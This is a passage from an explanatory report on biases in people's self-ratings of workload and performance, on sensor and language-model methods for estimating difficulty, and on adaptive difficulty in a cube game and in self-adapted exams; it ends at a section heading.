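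Delay alone may matter less. *The Effect of Intervening Task Performance on Subjective Workload Ratings* had 30 people rate a memory task with SWAT, either immediately, after a pause, or after more memory tasks. Neither the pause nor the extra tasks significantly changed the average rating, but each of the five conditions had only about six people.

### Weak performers and hard tasks

Self-ratings of performance can be checked against a score, and the direction of their error is much clearer. *Skill and self-knowledge* describes the best-known result, from a test of logical reasoning by Kruger and Dunning. People in the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile but on average placed themselves at the 68th. People in the top quarter placed themselves too low, but by less.

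Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that judging an answer takes the same skill as producing it. Someone who does not know a grammatical rule will break it and will also fail to notice. This became known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, and the usual objection to it is statistical. Suppose self-estimates centre on 70 and move by only 0.4 points for each point of true score:

estimate = 70 + 0.4 × (true score − 70)

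A person with a true score of 40 will report 58, which is 18 points too high. A person with a true score of 90 will report 78, which is 12 points too low. Weak performers overrate themselves and strong performers underrate themselves, although everyone follows the same rule. The weak performer's error is larger in this example only because 40 is further from 70 than 90 is, not because weak performers are worse at judging themselves.

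Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, asked what could produce such a rule in a reasonable person. In their model, people combine what they believed about their ability beforehand with their impression of how each answer went, and these impressions are sometimes wrong. Suppose everyone misjudges three answers in ten. Someone who gets 40 of 100 answers right will recognise 28 of them as right, and will also think that 18 of the 60 wrong ones are right, for a total of 46. Someone who gets 90 right will count 63 of those and three of the wrong ones, for a total of 66. A real gap of 50 points has shrunk to 20. If general optimism adds 12 points to each total, the estimates are 58 and 78, exactly as in the formula. (The model itself handles optimism by Bayesian inference, so it would not add the same amount to everyone.)

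This version of the model assumes that weak and strong performers misjudge their answers equally often. In a second version, weak performers misjudge theirs more often, as Kruger and Dunning believed. The shape of the curve distinguishes the two. If weak performers are worse judges, self-estimates should hardly change across the lowest scores and rise more steeply towards the top.

Detecting that difference takes a lot of data, so Jansen and colleagues repeated the original tests of grammar and logical reasoning with about 4,000 people each. The results favoured the second version. The statistical objection does make the familiar pattern poor evidence that weak performers are especially bad at judging themselves, but they do seem to be somewhat worse at telling which of their answers are right. The question is still open, because *Skill and self-knowledge* presents evidence against Kruger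 and Dunning's explanation.

For setting difficulty, the direction of the error matters more than its cause. If a designer uses self-estimates to set the next level, weak performers will get tasks that are too hard and strong performers will get tasks that are too easy. Subtracting the same number from every estimate would help the weak performers and hurt the strong ones. In the example, a designer who knew both the 70 and the 0.4 could recover the true scores by dividing each estimate's distance from 70 by 0.4. An estimate of 58 gives (58 − 70) / 0.4 = −30, so the true score is 70 − 30 = 40. But real estimates also contain noise, which this division would multiply by 2.5.

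Asking people how sure they are of their own estimates may not show which estimates to trust. *Unskilled and unaware* (Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) found that overestimation on exams grew as performance fell, and that among low performers, those whose estimates were further off were more sure of them. A system that trusted only the confident self-assessments could keep some of the least accurate ones.

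The same arithmetic gives a hard-easy effect, in which people overrate their performance on hard tasks and underrate it on easy ones. Applied to whole tests instead of people, the formula gives an average estimate of 62 for a hard test with an average score of 50, and 78 for an easy test with an average score of 90. People know that one test was harder, but do not adjust their estimates enough.

Not everyone is underconfident about easy items and overconfident about the hardest. In a memory experiment that Scheiter and colleagues describe, students who saw intelligence as something they could develop showed this pattern, but students who saw it as fixed were well calibrated at every level of difficulty. The first group wrongly took the effort they had spent on hard items as a sign that they would remember them.

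Errors in self-ratings depend on how hard a task looks as well as how hard it is. *The unskilled-and-unaware problem and performance feedback*, which is about monotonous and repetitive work, notes that unskilled people tend to strongly overestimate themselves when a task seems easy to them. This is consistent with the hard-easy effect, because a task can look easy and be hard. The riddle about the soldiers is one such task, and rating an AI answer that reads well but contains a subtle error could be another.

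### Tiredness that people stop noticing

Sleep loss provides the best evidence that people can get worse at a task without feeling much worse. In one laboratory experiment, 48 healthy adults spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, or went three nights without sleep. The performance of those given four or six hours kept getting worse, and by the end their deficits were as large as those after up to two nights with no sleep. Their sleepiness ratings jumped at first but then rose only slightly, and did not differ clearly between the four-hour and six-hour groups.

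*Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* summarises several experiments with much the same pattern, in which sleepiness rose clearly after the first short night and modestly after that. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, young men spent a week on restricted sleep. Their average sleepiness score, on a nine-point scale, rose from 3.22 to 4.66 by the fourth day, but only to 4.73 by the seventh.

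Performance does not level off in the same way. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* used a reaction-time test to count lapses of attention. With five hours in bed a night, people's lapses increased more than two and a half times as fast in the second week as in the first. With six and a half hours, lapses kept increasing in the second week, but no faster than in the first.

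Self-ratings therefore understate impairment, and the gap grows with time. Someone who reports the same tiredness on day ten as on day four may be performing considerably worse. The evidence is strong for sleepiness ratings but less direct for whether people know how impaired they are, because someone can feel no sleepier and still realise that they are making more mistakes. The evidence also comes from lost sleep, not long hours at a desk, which may tire people differently.

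Workload ratings are not a reliable measure of drowsiness. In *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction*, people felt markedly drowsier after a short night but often rated equally difficult tasks as less demanding than before, probably because of practice. Easy sessions also made people drowsier than hard sessions did, so a system that gave easier items to anyone who reported feeling sleepy might make them sleepier.

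### Why no single correction works

A fixed correction for bias, such as taking ten points off every workload rating, might suit an annotator who has just heard about a failed gold item and feels more stretched than the work justifies. It would be a mistake for someone in a second week of short nights, whose ratings are already too low. Upward and downward biases often affect the same person. For example, an annotator may be juggling two easy jobs, which raises the rating, after a morning of much harder ones, which may lower it. Nobody has measured how such effects combine.

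To correct a rating, a system would have to know which condition in the table applies to the person, but some of those conditions depend on what the system is trying to find out, such as how skilled the person is.

| Condition | Direction of the self-rating | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Several easy tasks at once | Workload too high for the performance | Fairly strong: consistent over ten comparisons, but small samples and laboratory tasks |
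| Extra effort to do well | Workload too high for the performance | Moderate: people differed in whether the effort paid off |
| Tasks that compete for the same mental resource | Workload too low for the performance | Moderate: many comparisons agree, some show nothing |
| Demand far beyond capacity | Workload probably too low | Weak: ratings seem to flatten out |
| Bad news about results | Effort too high (good news: too low) | Good: three experiments with fake feedback |
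| Slow, correct answer | Difficulty probably too high (quick, wrong answer: too low) | Good that ratings follow time; the direction is an inference |
| Demanding study | Own learning too low | Good: meta-analyses, though the links are modest |
| Just after harder work | Workload lower than before | Weak: several null results, and practice could explain the rest |
| One rating for a whole series | Usually higher than the average of separate ratings | Mixed: at least one experiment found the reverse |
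| Weak performers, or hard tasks | Own performance too high | Strong on direction for weak performers; cause disputed |
| Strong performers, or easy tasks | Own performance too low | Good, usually a smaller error |
| Many short nights in a row | Impairment increasingly understated | Strong for sleepiness ratings; indirect for awareness of mistakes |

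## How models infer workload and difficulty

A system can estimate workload without asking people to rate it, either by using sensors or the timing of their clicks, or by analyzing the task to predict how hard people will find it. Whether these methods avoid the errors in self-ratings depends largely on what the developers treated as the right answer when they trained the model.

### From sensor readings to a workload class

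In Szczepaniak and colleagues' cube game, the headset records gaze direction, pupil size and eye openness 90 times a second, and a wrist sensor records pulse and skin conductance 51 times a second. Software treats an eye less than 70 percent open as a blink and fills the resulting gap in the data by interpolating between the readings on either side. It also classifies each gaze reading as part of a fixation, when the eye rests on something, or a saccade, when it jumps to another point.

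Next, the software splits each minute of play into four 15-second windows and summarises each window in 28 numbers, called features. Of these, 21 summarise the window's more than 1,300 eye readings and include the number of blinks, the average length of a fixation and the peak speed of a saccade. The other seven come from the wrist sensor and include heart rate and the trend in skin conductance.

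A neural network designed for sequences (an LSTM) processes the four windows and outputs a probability for each class, for example 20 percent for "Too Easy", 50 for "Just Right" and 30 for "Too Difficult". Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the button the player pressed. The researchers penalized some training errors more heavily than others because they wanted the model to detect the two extremes even if it missed some "Just Right" minutes, so the mix of outputs partly reflects their priorities. The seven most informative features all came from the eye tracker, and most described saccades and fixations.

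Other researchers follow much the same steps with brain signals, usually electrical activity at the scalp or blood oxygen levels in the brain. An annotation platform could compute features from clicks, scrolling and time spent on each item, which need no extra equipment. However, a long pause may mean either that the rater is thinking hard or that something has interrupted them.

Pupil size alone can give a partial indication of workload. *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (2023), a survey, cites a driving-simulator experiment in which a model using eye features, particularly pupil size, predicted workload with more than 80 percent accuracy. *Workload-Aware Systems and Interfaces for Cognitive Augmentation* (2020) describes a prototype that set multiplication problems. Each person first did an easy set and a hard set as calibration, and a classifier learned to distinguish the two by that person's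 pupil size. The prototype then switched to easy problems when it detected high workload and to hard ones when it detected low workload. Accuracy averaged 79 percent and ranged from 64 to 99 percent between people. These figures apply only to people who have completed the calibration.

### Why the test needs new people

In the earlier example, Ana had a fast pulse and low workload ratings, while Ben had a slow pulse and high ratings. Suppose a researcher counts any rating above 50 as heavy workload and trains a model on their data. The rule "a pulse under 75 means heavy workload" gets every trial right, and it will probably keep doing so on new trials from Ana and Ben. But the model has only learned to tell Ben from Ana. The rule is useless for a third person, and it links heavy workload to a slower pulse when each person's pulse actually rises with workload.

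The remedy is to train the model on everyone except one person, test it on that person, and repeat for each person. In this test, the game's model matched 52 percent of players' ratings, compared with about 33 percent for guessing among three classes. The designers wanted new players to start without calibration, so they scaled every feature by the average and spread of the training group. Someone with an unusually fast resting pulse may therefore look overloaded all the time.

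*A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) covers 75 studies of workload models. Average accuracy was 85.6 percent when researchers tested a model on the same people it was trained on and 80.3 percent when they tested it on new people. The five-point gap is probably a poor measure of how much accuracy a model loses on new people, because the averages come from different studies, 44 in one group and 13 in the other, with different tasks. Drops within a single study are more informative. In one study the review describes, accuracy was 95 percent within a level of difficulty, 72 percent across levels and 54 percent on a different task.

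Reported accuracy can be too high even when a model is trained and tested on one person's data. Neighbouring windows from the same minute are nearly identical, so randomly splitting windows between training and testing means partly testing the model on its training data. Schroeder's (2025) doctoral thesis on brain and heart signals, *Measurement Criteria for Neurophysiological Monitoring and Neuroadaptive Interfaces*, estimated how such choices bias reported accuracy. Schroeder also collected data from 80 people at three levels of load in two tasks. Models separated the extreme levels with 80 to 90 percent accuracy, but accuracy was only about 60 percent for subtle differences, such as between low and medium effort. This is a problem for adaptive difficulty, which mostly works in small steps.

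Many researchers create large differences in workload by adding a second task. Szczepaniak and colleagues point out that a model can then score well by recognising the eye movements the extra task requires, whatever the person's workload. Such a model would not help a system that raises difficulty only by speeding up the cubes.

### What a perfect model of self-ratings would reproduce

The game's model learned from the buttons that players pressed, so its accuracy was measured against those same presses. Novak, Hass and colleagues (2024) point out in *Effects of adaptation accuracy and magnitude in affect-aware difficulty adaptation* that if a questionnaire supplies the right answers, a classifier that always outputs what the user reported is 100 percent accurate. It also reproduces all of the user's bias.

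Suppose people play 1,000 one-minute trials. The task exceeds their capacity in 200 trials, and they press "Too Difficult" in all of them. They also press it in 160 of the 800 manageable trials. Of the 360 "Too Difficult" labels in the training data, 44 percent are therefore wrong about capacity. If models are scored on how often they match the labels, a model that reproduces every label scores 100 percent, although it is right about capacity in only 840 trials. A model that is right about capacity in every trial scores 84 percent.

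In the real game, players rated 17 percent of single-task minutes and 21 percent of dual-task minutes "Too Difficult", but nobody knows how many of those minutes were manageable.

A model can learn the bias only if the sensors can distinguish the 160 trials from the other 640. If the 160 presses were accidents, unrelated to anything the sensors record, all 800 manageable trials would look alike in the sensor data, and the model would learn to give each a 20 percent chance of "Too Difficult". Since that is not the most probable class, the model would classify all 800 correctly. Training on many labels would have averaged out the random errors.

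All 160 wrong labels could instead come from 200 manageable trials in which people did two easy tasks at once, which Yeh and Wickens found feels harder than performance suggests. The sensors can easily detect a second task, and 80 percent of the labels in those trials are "Too Difficult", so the model would output "Too Difficult" for all 200. It would make 40 more errors than the people did.

A model trained on many people mostly learns the bias they share, not each person's quirks. The player who presses "Too Difficult" whenever the gap falls below 2.2 seconds might get harder levels from a model trained on bolder players. If most players are as cautious as this one, the model will reproduce their bias.

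The problem is more common in some fields than in others. In affective computing, where models infer emotions as well as workload, Novak and colleagues write that researchers usually take their labels from self-report questionnaires. Among 75 studies of workload models, Das and colleagues counted 21 (28 percent) that trained on self-ratings and another seven that used self-ratings alongside other labels or blended with them. Forty-one studies (55 percent) took their labels from objective criteria, mostly the task's difficulty level or people's performance.

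### Other labels to train on

Replacing self-ratings removes their bias but brings in other assumptions.

| Training label | Assumption | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty level of the task | The same level is equally heavy for everyone | A speed that overloads a beginner is light work for an expert |
| Performance | Poor results mean overload | A bored or careless person looks overloaded, and one who copes by straining looks relaxed |
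| Performance adjusted for difficulty | One scale of difficulty and one of ability explain the results | A lawyer finds legal items easy and medical ones hard |
| Accuracy on gold items | Gold items resemble the rest, and errors on them come from overload | An annotator recognises the gold items and takes more care over them |

The adjustment for difficulty usually relies on the Rasch model, which test designers use to separate how able a person is from how hard a question is. Write θ for the person's ability and β for the item's difficulty:

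P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

The Rasch model is the Bradley-Terry formula with a person and an item in place of two answers. For an item with a difficulty of 1, someone with an ability of 2 has a 73 percent chance of getting it right, and someone with an ability of 0 has a 27 percent chance. A researcher can therefore label the same item light for the first person and heavy for the second.

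Das and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by McKendrick and others that compared labels of this kind with labels based on difficulty alone. Models predicted the Rasch labels better from blood-oxygen signals. Performance was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random heavy-workload trial above a random light one, so guessing would score 0.5. The AUC was about 0.91 within a task and about 0.81 for people whose data the model had not been trained on. The higher AUC is encouraging, but it shows only that the labels are easier to predict, not that they are more accurate.

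Gold items come closest to what an AI developer cares about, but they are too few to label short periods of work. If an annotator is right 80 percent of the time, chance typically moves the score on ten gold items by about 13 percentage points. A drop from nine correct in the morning to seven in the afternoon is therefore weak evidence of a real change. With 100 gold items, chance typically moves the score by four points, but if one item in ten is gold, the annotator has to label 1,000 items to complete that many.

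### Language models as judges of difficulty

The Rasch model requires β, the difficulty of each item. Test publishers estimate β by trying new questions on hundreds of people, which is too slow for a platform that receives new items all day. A language model can estimate it in seconds.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested how well 21 models could estimate the difficulty of exam questions. They used four question banks whose difficulty was known from real test-takers, and gave each model the question, the options and the correct answer. They then compared the models' order of difficulty with the order from the test-taker data, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

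| Question bank | Questions | Average of 21 models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 667 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.28 means a model ranks two random questions correctly by difficulty about 59 percent of the time, and a correlation of 0.44 means 65 percent. GPT-5 is better than GPT-4.1 at solving problems but was worse at estimating their difficulty on everything except medicine. The estimates clustered in a narrow range and tended towards "easy".

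A likely reason is that the questions are easy for the models. Li and colleagues also had the 21 models answer the questions, treated them as students, and fitted the Rasch formula to their right and wrong answers. The resulting β values, which describe difficulty for models, correlated with human difficulty at 0.13 in medicine and 0.39 in SAT maths, about as well as the average model's estimates and worse than the best model's. Of the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70 percent were answered correctly by more than 90 percent of the models. When nearly every model gets a question right, the answers give the formula almost no information for ranking it.

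Asking a model to play a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, averaging the estimates a model gave with and without such roles raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47 and GPT-4.1's from 0.44 to 0.51. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise averaging out rather than to successful role-play. Averaging across different models has less potential to improve the estimates, because the models agreed with one another more than with people and so shared many of their errors.

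Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, had Claude Opus 5 rate 201 questions from the same medical bank and 158 from the US exam for physician assistants. Its ratings correlated with human difficulty at 0.44 for the medical bank and 0.49 for the physician assistant exam. Both are above GPT-5's 0.36 in medicine, but with so few questions the difference could be chance.

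Xiong and colleagues also tested six models with downloadable weights, asking them either to rate each question's difficulty or to pick the harder of two questions. They used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into a single scale. Comparisons beat ratings in 11 of 12 cases. For the best judge, Google's Gemma 4, the correlation on the medical bank rose from 0.35 with ratings to 0.42 with comparisons. Most models got about 95 percent of the benefit from 10 to 15 comparisons per question. More comparisons did not help a poor judge. The older Gemma 3's correlation on the physician-assistant questions stayed near 0.06 whether it made five comparisons per question or forty.

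### Right order, wrong scale

A rank correlation doesn't measure how hard a model rates the questions overall. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) reports that ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school-leaving exam, although the best of them ranked the questions moderately well. The models did worse on questions with pictures, which they received as text descriptions. Telling them about the students' background changed their estimates only slightly and inconsistently, so they were poor at judging difficulty for a particular group. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a similar pattern when models take the test themselves. The resulting difficulty estimates keep part of the correct order, but their overall level shifts and their spread shrinks.

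Suppose three items have true difficulties of 20, 50 and 80, and a model estimates 25, 32 and 39. The estimates are in the right order, but a system that sends anything above 40 to its most experienced annotators will send them none of these items. A developer who knows the true difficulty of a few items can fit a straight line and use it to rescale the estimates. Here the line multiplies the differences between estimates by more than four, and the noise by the same factor.

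The lean towards "easy" does not carry over to estimates of time. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 software tickets, short descriptions of a bug to fix or a feature to add. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the time developers took, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is close, considering that Claude had only the ticket's title and description while the developers knew the code. But Claude overestimated short tasks, underestimated long ones and tended to overestimate overall. Showing it ten tickets with their true times lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.39.

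The research organisation METR, which tests what AI systems can do, had GPT-5 read records of coding sessions and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports that these estimates correlated at 0.83 with those of METR's staff on a logarithmic scale. It would be unfair to compare this with Anthropic's 0.46 on the same kind of scale, because METR used 34 human estimates as the right answers, not recorded times, so GPT-5 could score well by making the same mistakes as the staff. Most of GPT-5's estimates were longer than the staff's. METR suggests that its staff specialise in the tasks they do and finish them faster than a generic engineer would. GPT-5 was therefore estimating task demand, not the staff's workload.

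### Models that rate their own effort

A model's estimate of what people find hard does little to predict where the model itself will fail. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, models' difficulty estimates predicted the models' own wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. GPT-5 reached 0.67.

Asking a model about its own work gives a better signal. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models do 38 kinds of task and then rate their effort, ability, confidence and four other qualities from 1 to 10. Effort and ability usually predicted errors better than confidence did. Using the best single rating for each model instead of confidence raised the AUC by about 7 to 10 points on average, though picking the best rating after seeing the results overstates the gain. Effort ratings were also less over-optimistic. They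 worked best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence ratings worked better on recall tasks. For people solving riddles with tempting wrong answers, confidence was the better predictor. The paper treats the models' ratings only as predictors and takes no position on whether they reflect real self-monitoring.

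## What happens when the person or the model sets the difficulty

To test whether a system should override people's self-ratings, researchers can let the ratings set the difficulty for a while, then let the model set it, and compare the results. Szczepaniak and colleagues did this with their cube game. Exam researchers have made a similar comparison since the 1980s by letting some examinees choose how hard the next question is. Aviation researchers have tried choosing training tasks by effort, by performance and by the trainee's preference.

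### The cube game with player or model in control

Szczepaniak and colleagues trained their model on 74 people and then ran it live with new players, 51 of whom gave usable data. Each player did four rounds of eight one-minute levels. Two rounds involved only the cubes. In the other two, the game also read out five numbers during each level, and the player entered the sum at the end. For each kind of task, the player's own ratings set the speed in one round and the model's outputs did in the other. Players rated every level without knowing that their answers could change the speed.

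The gap between cubes started at 2.6 seconds. As usual, it changed by 0.3 seconds after either extreme answer and shortened by 0.1 seconds after "Just Right".

| Average result | Model in control | Player in control |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the last level, cubes only | 1.76 s | 1.79 s |
| Gap at the last level, cubes and arithmetic | 1.73 s | 1.98 s |
| Cubes hit, cubes only | 90.9% | 90.3% |
| Cubes hit, cubes and arithmetic | 89.7% | 93.3% |
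| Wrong sums | 18.6% | 15.0% |

With cubes alone, it made almost no difference whether the model or the players' own ratings set the difficulty. When players also did arithmetic, the model led to a faster game, with about 69 cubes a minute at the last level compared with 61 under the players' ratings. This difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.025, or 0.05 after correcting for two comparisons). Players also filled in NASA-TLX after each round. Adding arithmetic clearly raised their scores, but the method of setting the difficulty made no significant difference to the total or to any of the six scales, including frustration.

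Players hit a smaller share of the cubes at the model's faster pace, so the researchers multiplied each hit rate by a factor that grew with the speed of the game. This weighted score did not differ significantly between model and player control, and neither did the share of wrong sums. The researchers concluded that people doing two things at once underestimate how much more they can manage, which they call a conservatism bias, and that a model can therefore raise the difficulty further without hurting their performance.

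They explain it partly by Yeh and Wickens's theory that ratings reflect effort more than performance. Players may also have assumed that two tasks must be harder than one. Their ratings seemed to depend on how many cubes they had missed, with little allowance for how fast the cubes were coming.

Other research on games has found the opposite bias. Szczepaniak and colleagues discuss an experiment by Constant and Levieux in which players bet on themselves before each round, and adaptive difficulty made them overconfident. The difference may arise because a bet is a prediction, which invites optimism, while a rating describes work already done. If so, asking "How hard was that?" and "How hard a level can you manage next?" could produce errors in opposite directions, and a designer would need a different correction for each.

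### Whether the model detected spare capacity

The claim that players were too cautious assumes that the model's outputs were better evidence of players' capacity than their own ratings. Several calculations based on the paper's published figures, but not made in the paper, cast doubt on this assumption.

Players pressed "Just Right" 52 percent of the time with cubes alone and 62 percent with arithmetic. A program that always output "Just Right" would therefore have matched their ratings about 57 percent of the time, compared with the model's 36.7 percent. This comparison is a little unfair because the researchers deliberately trained the model to catch the two extremes, but it did not catch those well either. Players agreed with 27 percent of its "Too Difficult" outputs and 31 percent of its "Too Easy" outputs, compared with 19 and 24 percent for levels picked at random. Agreement ranged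 from 2 of 32 levels for one player to 19 of 32 for another.

For 30 percent of all levels, the player pressed "Just Right" and the model output "Too Easy". When the model was in control, each of these outputs made the next gap 0.2 seconds shorter than the player's answer would have. This disagreement alone does not prove the model wrong, but a model that leans toward "Too Easy" will take people to harder levels whatever state they are in.

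The step rule also moves everyone towards harder levels. Even a player who always pressed "Just Right" would still reach 1.9 seconds. Players' actual ratings took them to 1.79 and 1.98 seconds, so on average their answers moved the game only about a tenth of a second from that level.

Szczepaniak and colleagues proposed to judge the model by whether it brought players to about the same final level as their own ratings did. If it did not, they wrote, that "should be evidence for failure of the adaptive system". By this test the model did well with cubes alone, ending 0.03 seconds from the players' level, but it missed by 0.25 seconds with arithmetic. A program that always output "Just Right" would have missed by 0.11 seconds with cubes alone and 0.08 seconds with arithmetic. The researchers nevertheless treat the model's larger miss as the players' error. Yet in the caption to their chart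 of final levels, they write that the model was less effective than self-assessment when players had to divide their attention.

Random answers could have produced about the same final levels as the model. Suppose "Too Easy" were chosen 55 percent of the time, "Just Right" 22 percent and "Too Difficult" 23 percent, a mix consistent with the model's accuracy figures. The gap would shrink by an average of 0.118 seconds per step and reach about 1.77 seconds after seven steps, compared with 1.76 and 1.73 under the model. The standard deviation of players' final gaps would be about 0.64 seconds, compared with 0.55 and 0.60 under the model and 0.38 and 0.53 under the players' own ratings. A loop that responds to the player should reduce this spread by slowing the game for anyone it has pushed too far, although real differences in capacity would increase it. The spread therefore gives little evidence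 that the model's outputs were far from random, though it does not prove that they were close to random.

The 0.25-second difference that supports the conservatism bias also represents only a small difference in players' behavior. Pressing "Too Difficult" once instead of "Just Right" changes the final gap by 0.4 seconds, so five players in eight each doing this once during the round would account for the whole difference.

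It is also unclear whether the model's effect depended on arithmetic. The effect was 0.25 seconds with arithmetic and 0.03 seconds without it, but a direct test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.080, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Two effects do not necessarily differ just because one is significant and the other is not.

### Whether the harder levels were free

The difference in performance was not significant, but the model may still have made players less accurate. They got 3.6 percentage points more sums wrong when it set the difficulty, and the 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the reported test statistic, runs from about 1.6 points fewer errors to 8.8 points more. To show that the two methods were equivalent, the researchers would have had to decide in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then rule out anything larger.

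Players also missed 10.3 percent of cubes under the model, compared with 6.7 percent under their own control. Whether this counts as a loss depends on how heavily the score weights speed. The weighting used here may suit a game, but it would need a separate justification if each miss were a wrong label. If players had capacity to spare, they should have been able to speed up without missing many more cubes, which would have raised their weighted scores, but those scores did not clearly rise.

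The researchers also found that the share of cubes players hit differed more across the players' own ratings than across the model's outputs. They took this as a sign that the model was more objective, because visible misses affected its outputs less. But outputs with a large random component would produce the same pattern. If a model answered at random, players would hit about the same share of cubes whichever answer it gave.

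The results provide little evidence about training, the purpose of the game. Players' weighted scores rose at the same rate under both kinds of control. But these scores go up as the game gets faster, and the rule speeds it up unless at least a quarter of the answers are "Too Difficult". The scores show that players kept up. Players did better in their second round of each kind, so they probably learned something, but the other controller was always setting the speed by then. Nobody tested them afterwards at a common speed.

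Szczepaniak and colleagues also observed that players pressed the two extreme buttons less often in the live game than in the earlier experiment that supplied the training data. In their view, even a moderately accurate model can keep people at a comfortable level. But the earlier experiment jumped at random between four speeds, with gaps from 1.6 to 3.1 seconds. The live game's smaller steps could therefore explain the improvement, regardless of how they were chosen.

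It is plausible that players were too cautious, and some evidence supports this. The model's outputs were somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.6. Practice probably does not explain why the game ran faster under the model, because 28 of the 51 players did the model's arithmetic round before their own. Yeh and Wickens also found independently that pairs of easy tasks feel harder than performance suggests. But the experiment shows only that players could cope with a slightly faster game, with somewhat more misses. A model that tends to output "Too Easy" would produce that result even if it detected nothing about the players.

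### Exams in which people choose the difficulty

Players in the cube game did not know what the buttons did, so they never knowingly chose a level. In a self-adapted test, examinees knowingly pick the difficulty of each question just before they see it. The usual alternative is a computerised adaptive test. The computer estimates the person's ability after every answer, then gives a harder question if the answer was right and an easier one if it was wrong (Akhtar, 2024, *Assessing Fluid Reasoning with Computerized Adaptive Testing*). Everyone gets about half of the questions right, and the score depends on which ones.

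Both kinds of test can use the Rasch model to score answers, so choosing easy questions doesn't have to lower a person's score. Someone who gets 80 percent right on questions with a difficulty of 0 has an estimated ability of about 1.4, the same as someone who gets 50 percent right on questions with a difficulty of 1.4. But in the cube game, the researchers treated the level a player reached as an outcome, so a cautious player looked less capable.

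*Self-Adapted Testing* (Rocklin and O'Donnell, 1987) compared a test in which people chose the difficulty of their questions with two fixed tests of verbal ability, one fairly easy and one fairly hard, all drawn from the same bank of questions. People who chose for themselves got higher ability estimates, and test anxiety affected their results less. Most people chose harder questions as the test went on. Anxious people started with easier ones but moved up as fast as everyone else. These results are more encouraging about self-chosen difficulty than the example of the player who never goes below a gap of 2.1 seconds, although an anxious person would still spend most of a short test at a lower level.

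A fixed test is easy to improve on, since many of its questions will be far too hard or too easy for any given person. Later researchers therefore compared self-adapted tests with computerised adaptive ones. *Differences Between Self-Adapted and Computerized Adaptive Tests* (Pitkin and Vispoel, 2001), a meta-analysis of these studies, found that people who took self-adapted tests scored 0.12 standard deviations higher and were 0.19 standard deviations less anxious afterwards. A gain of 0.12 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

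Individual studies often missed an effect this small. In *The Role of Anxiety in Examinee Preference for Self-Adapted Testing* (Wise, 1993), 377 students took one of the two kinds of algebra test or chose between them. The expected differences in scores and anxiety between the two tests did not appear. But if the three groups were about equal in size, chance alone would typically have shifted the score difference by about 0.13 standard deviations, enough to hide the average effect in the meta-analysis. A review by Rocklin (1994), also called *Self-Adapted Testing*, describes higher scores in some studies and only a weaker influence of anxiety in others.

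### The cost in precision

A self-adapted test usually takes more questions to reach the same precision. *Computer Adaptive Tests (CAT), Item Selection, Standard Errors and Stopping Rules* gives the formula for the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in an ability estimate. If P is a person's chance of getting a question right, then

standard error = 1 / √(sum of P × (1 − P) over all questions)

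Each question contributes most when P is 50 percent, because the tester is then least able to predict the answer. A question that someone is almost sure to get right reveals little when they do. The formula also shows how many questions a test needs for a standard error of 0.4 on the Rasch scale:

| Chance of a right answer | Information per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 25 |
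| 70% | 0.21 | about 30 |
| 80% | 0.16 | about 39 |
| 90% | 0.09 | about 69 |

The more cautious people are, the more extra questions they need. Someone who likes to get 70 percent right needs about five extra questions, while someone who likes to get 90 percent right needs nearly three times as many questions as the computer would have used.

The experimental results match the formula. In *Individual Differences and Test Administration Procedures* (Vispoel, Rocklin and Wang, 1994), college students took vocabulary tests drawn from one question bank. The computerised adaptive test was the most precise and efficient, followed by the self-adapted test and then the fixed one. *Psychometric Characteristics of Computer-Adaptive and Self-Adaptive Vocabulary Tests* (Vispoel, 1998) also found that the computerised adaptive tests were more reliable and took less time than the self-adapted ones. Telling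 people after each question whether they were right shortened both kinds of test, especially for those with medium or high test anxiety.

The computerised adaptive test has much better information for setting difficulty than the model in the cube game. It selects the next question using answers that can be marked right or wrong, and its developers have already measured how hard each question is. Its advantage over self-choice therefore gives only weak support for choosing difficulty from eye movements, and little evidence about work that has no answer key.

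### Why people score higher when they choose

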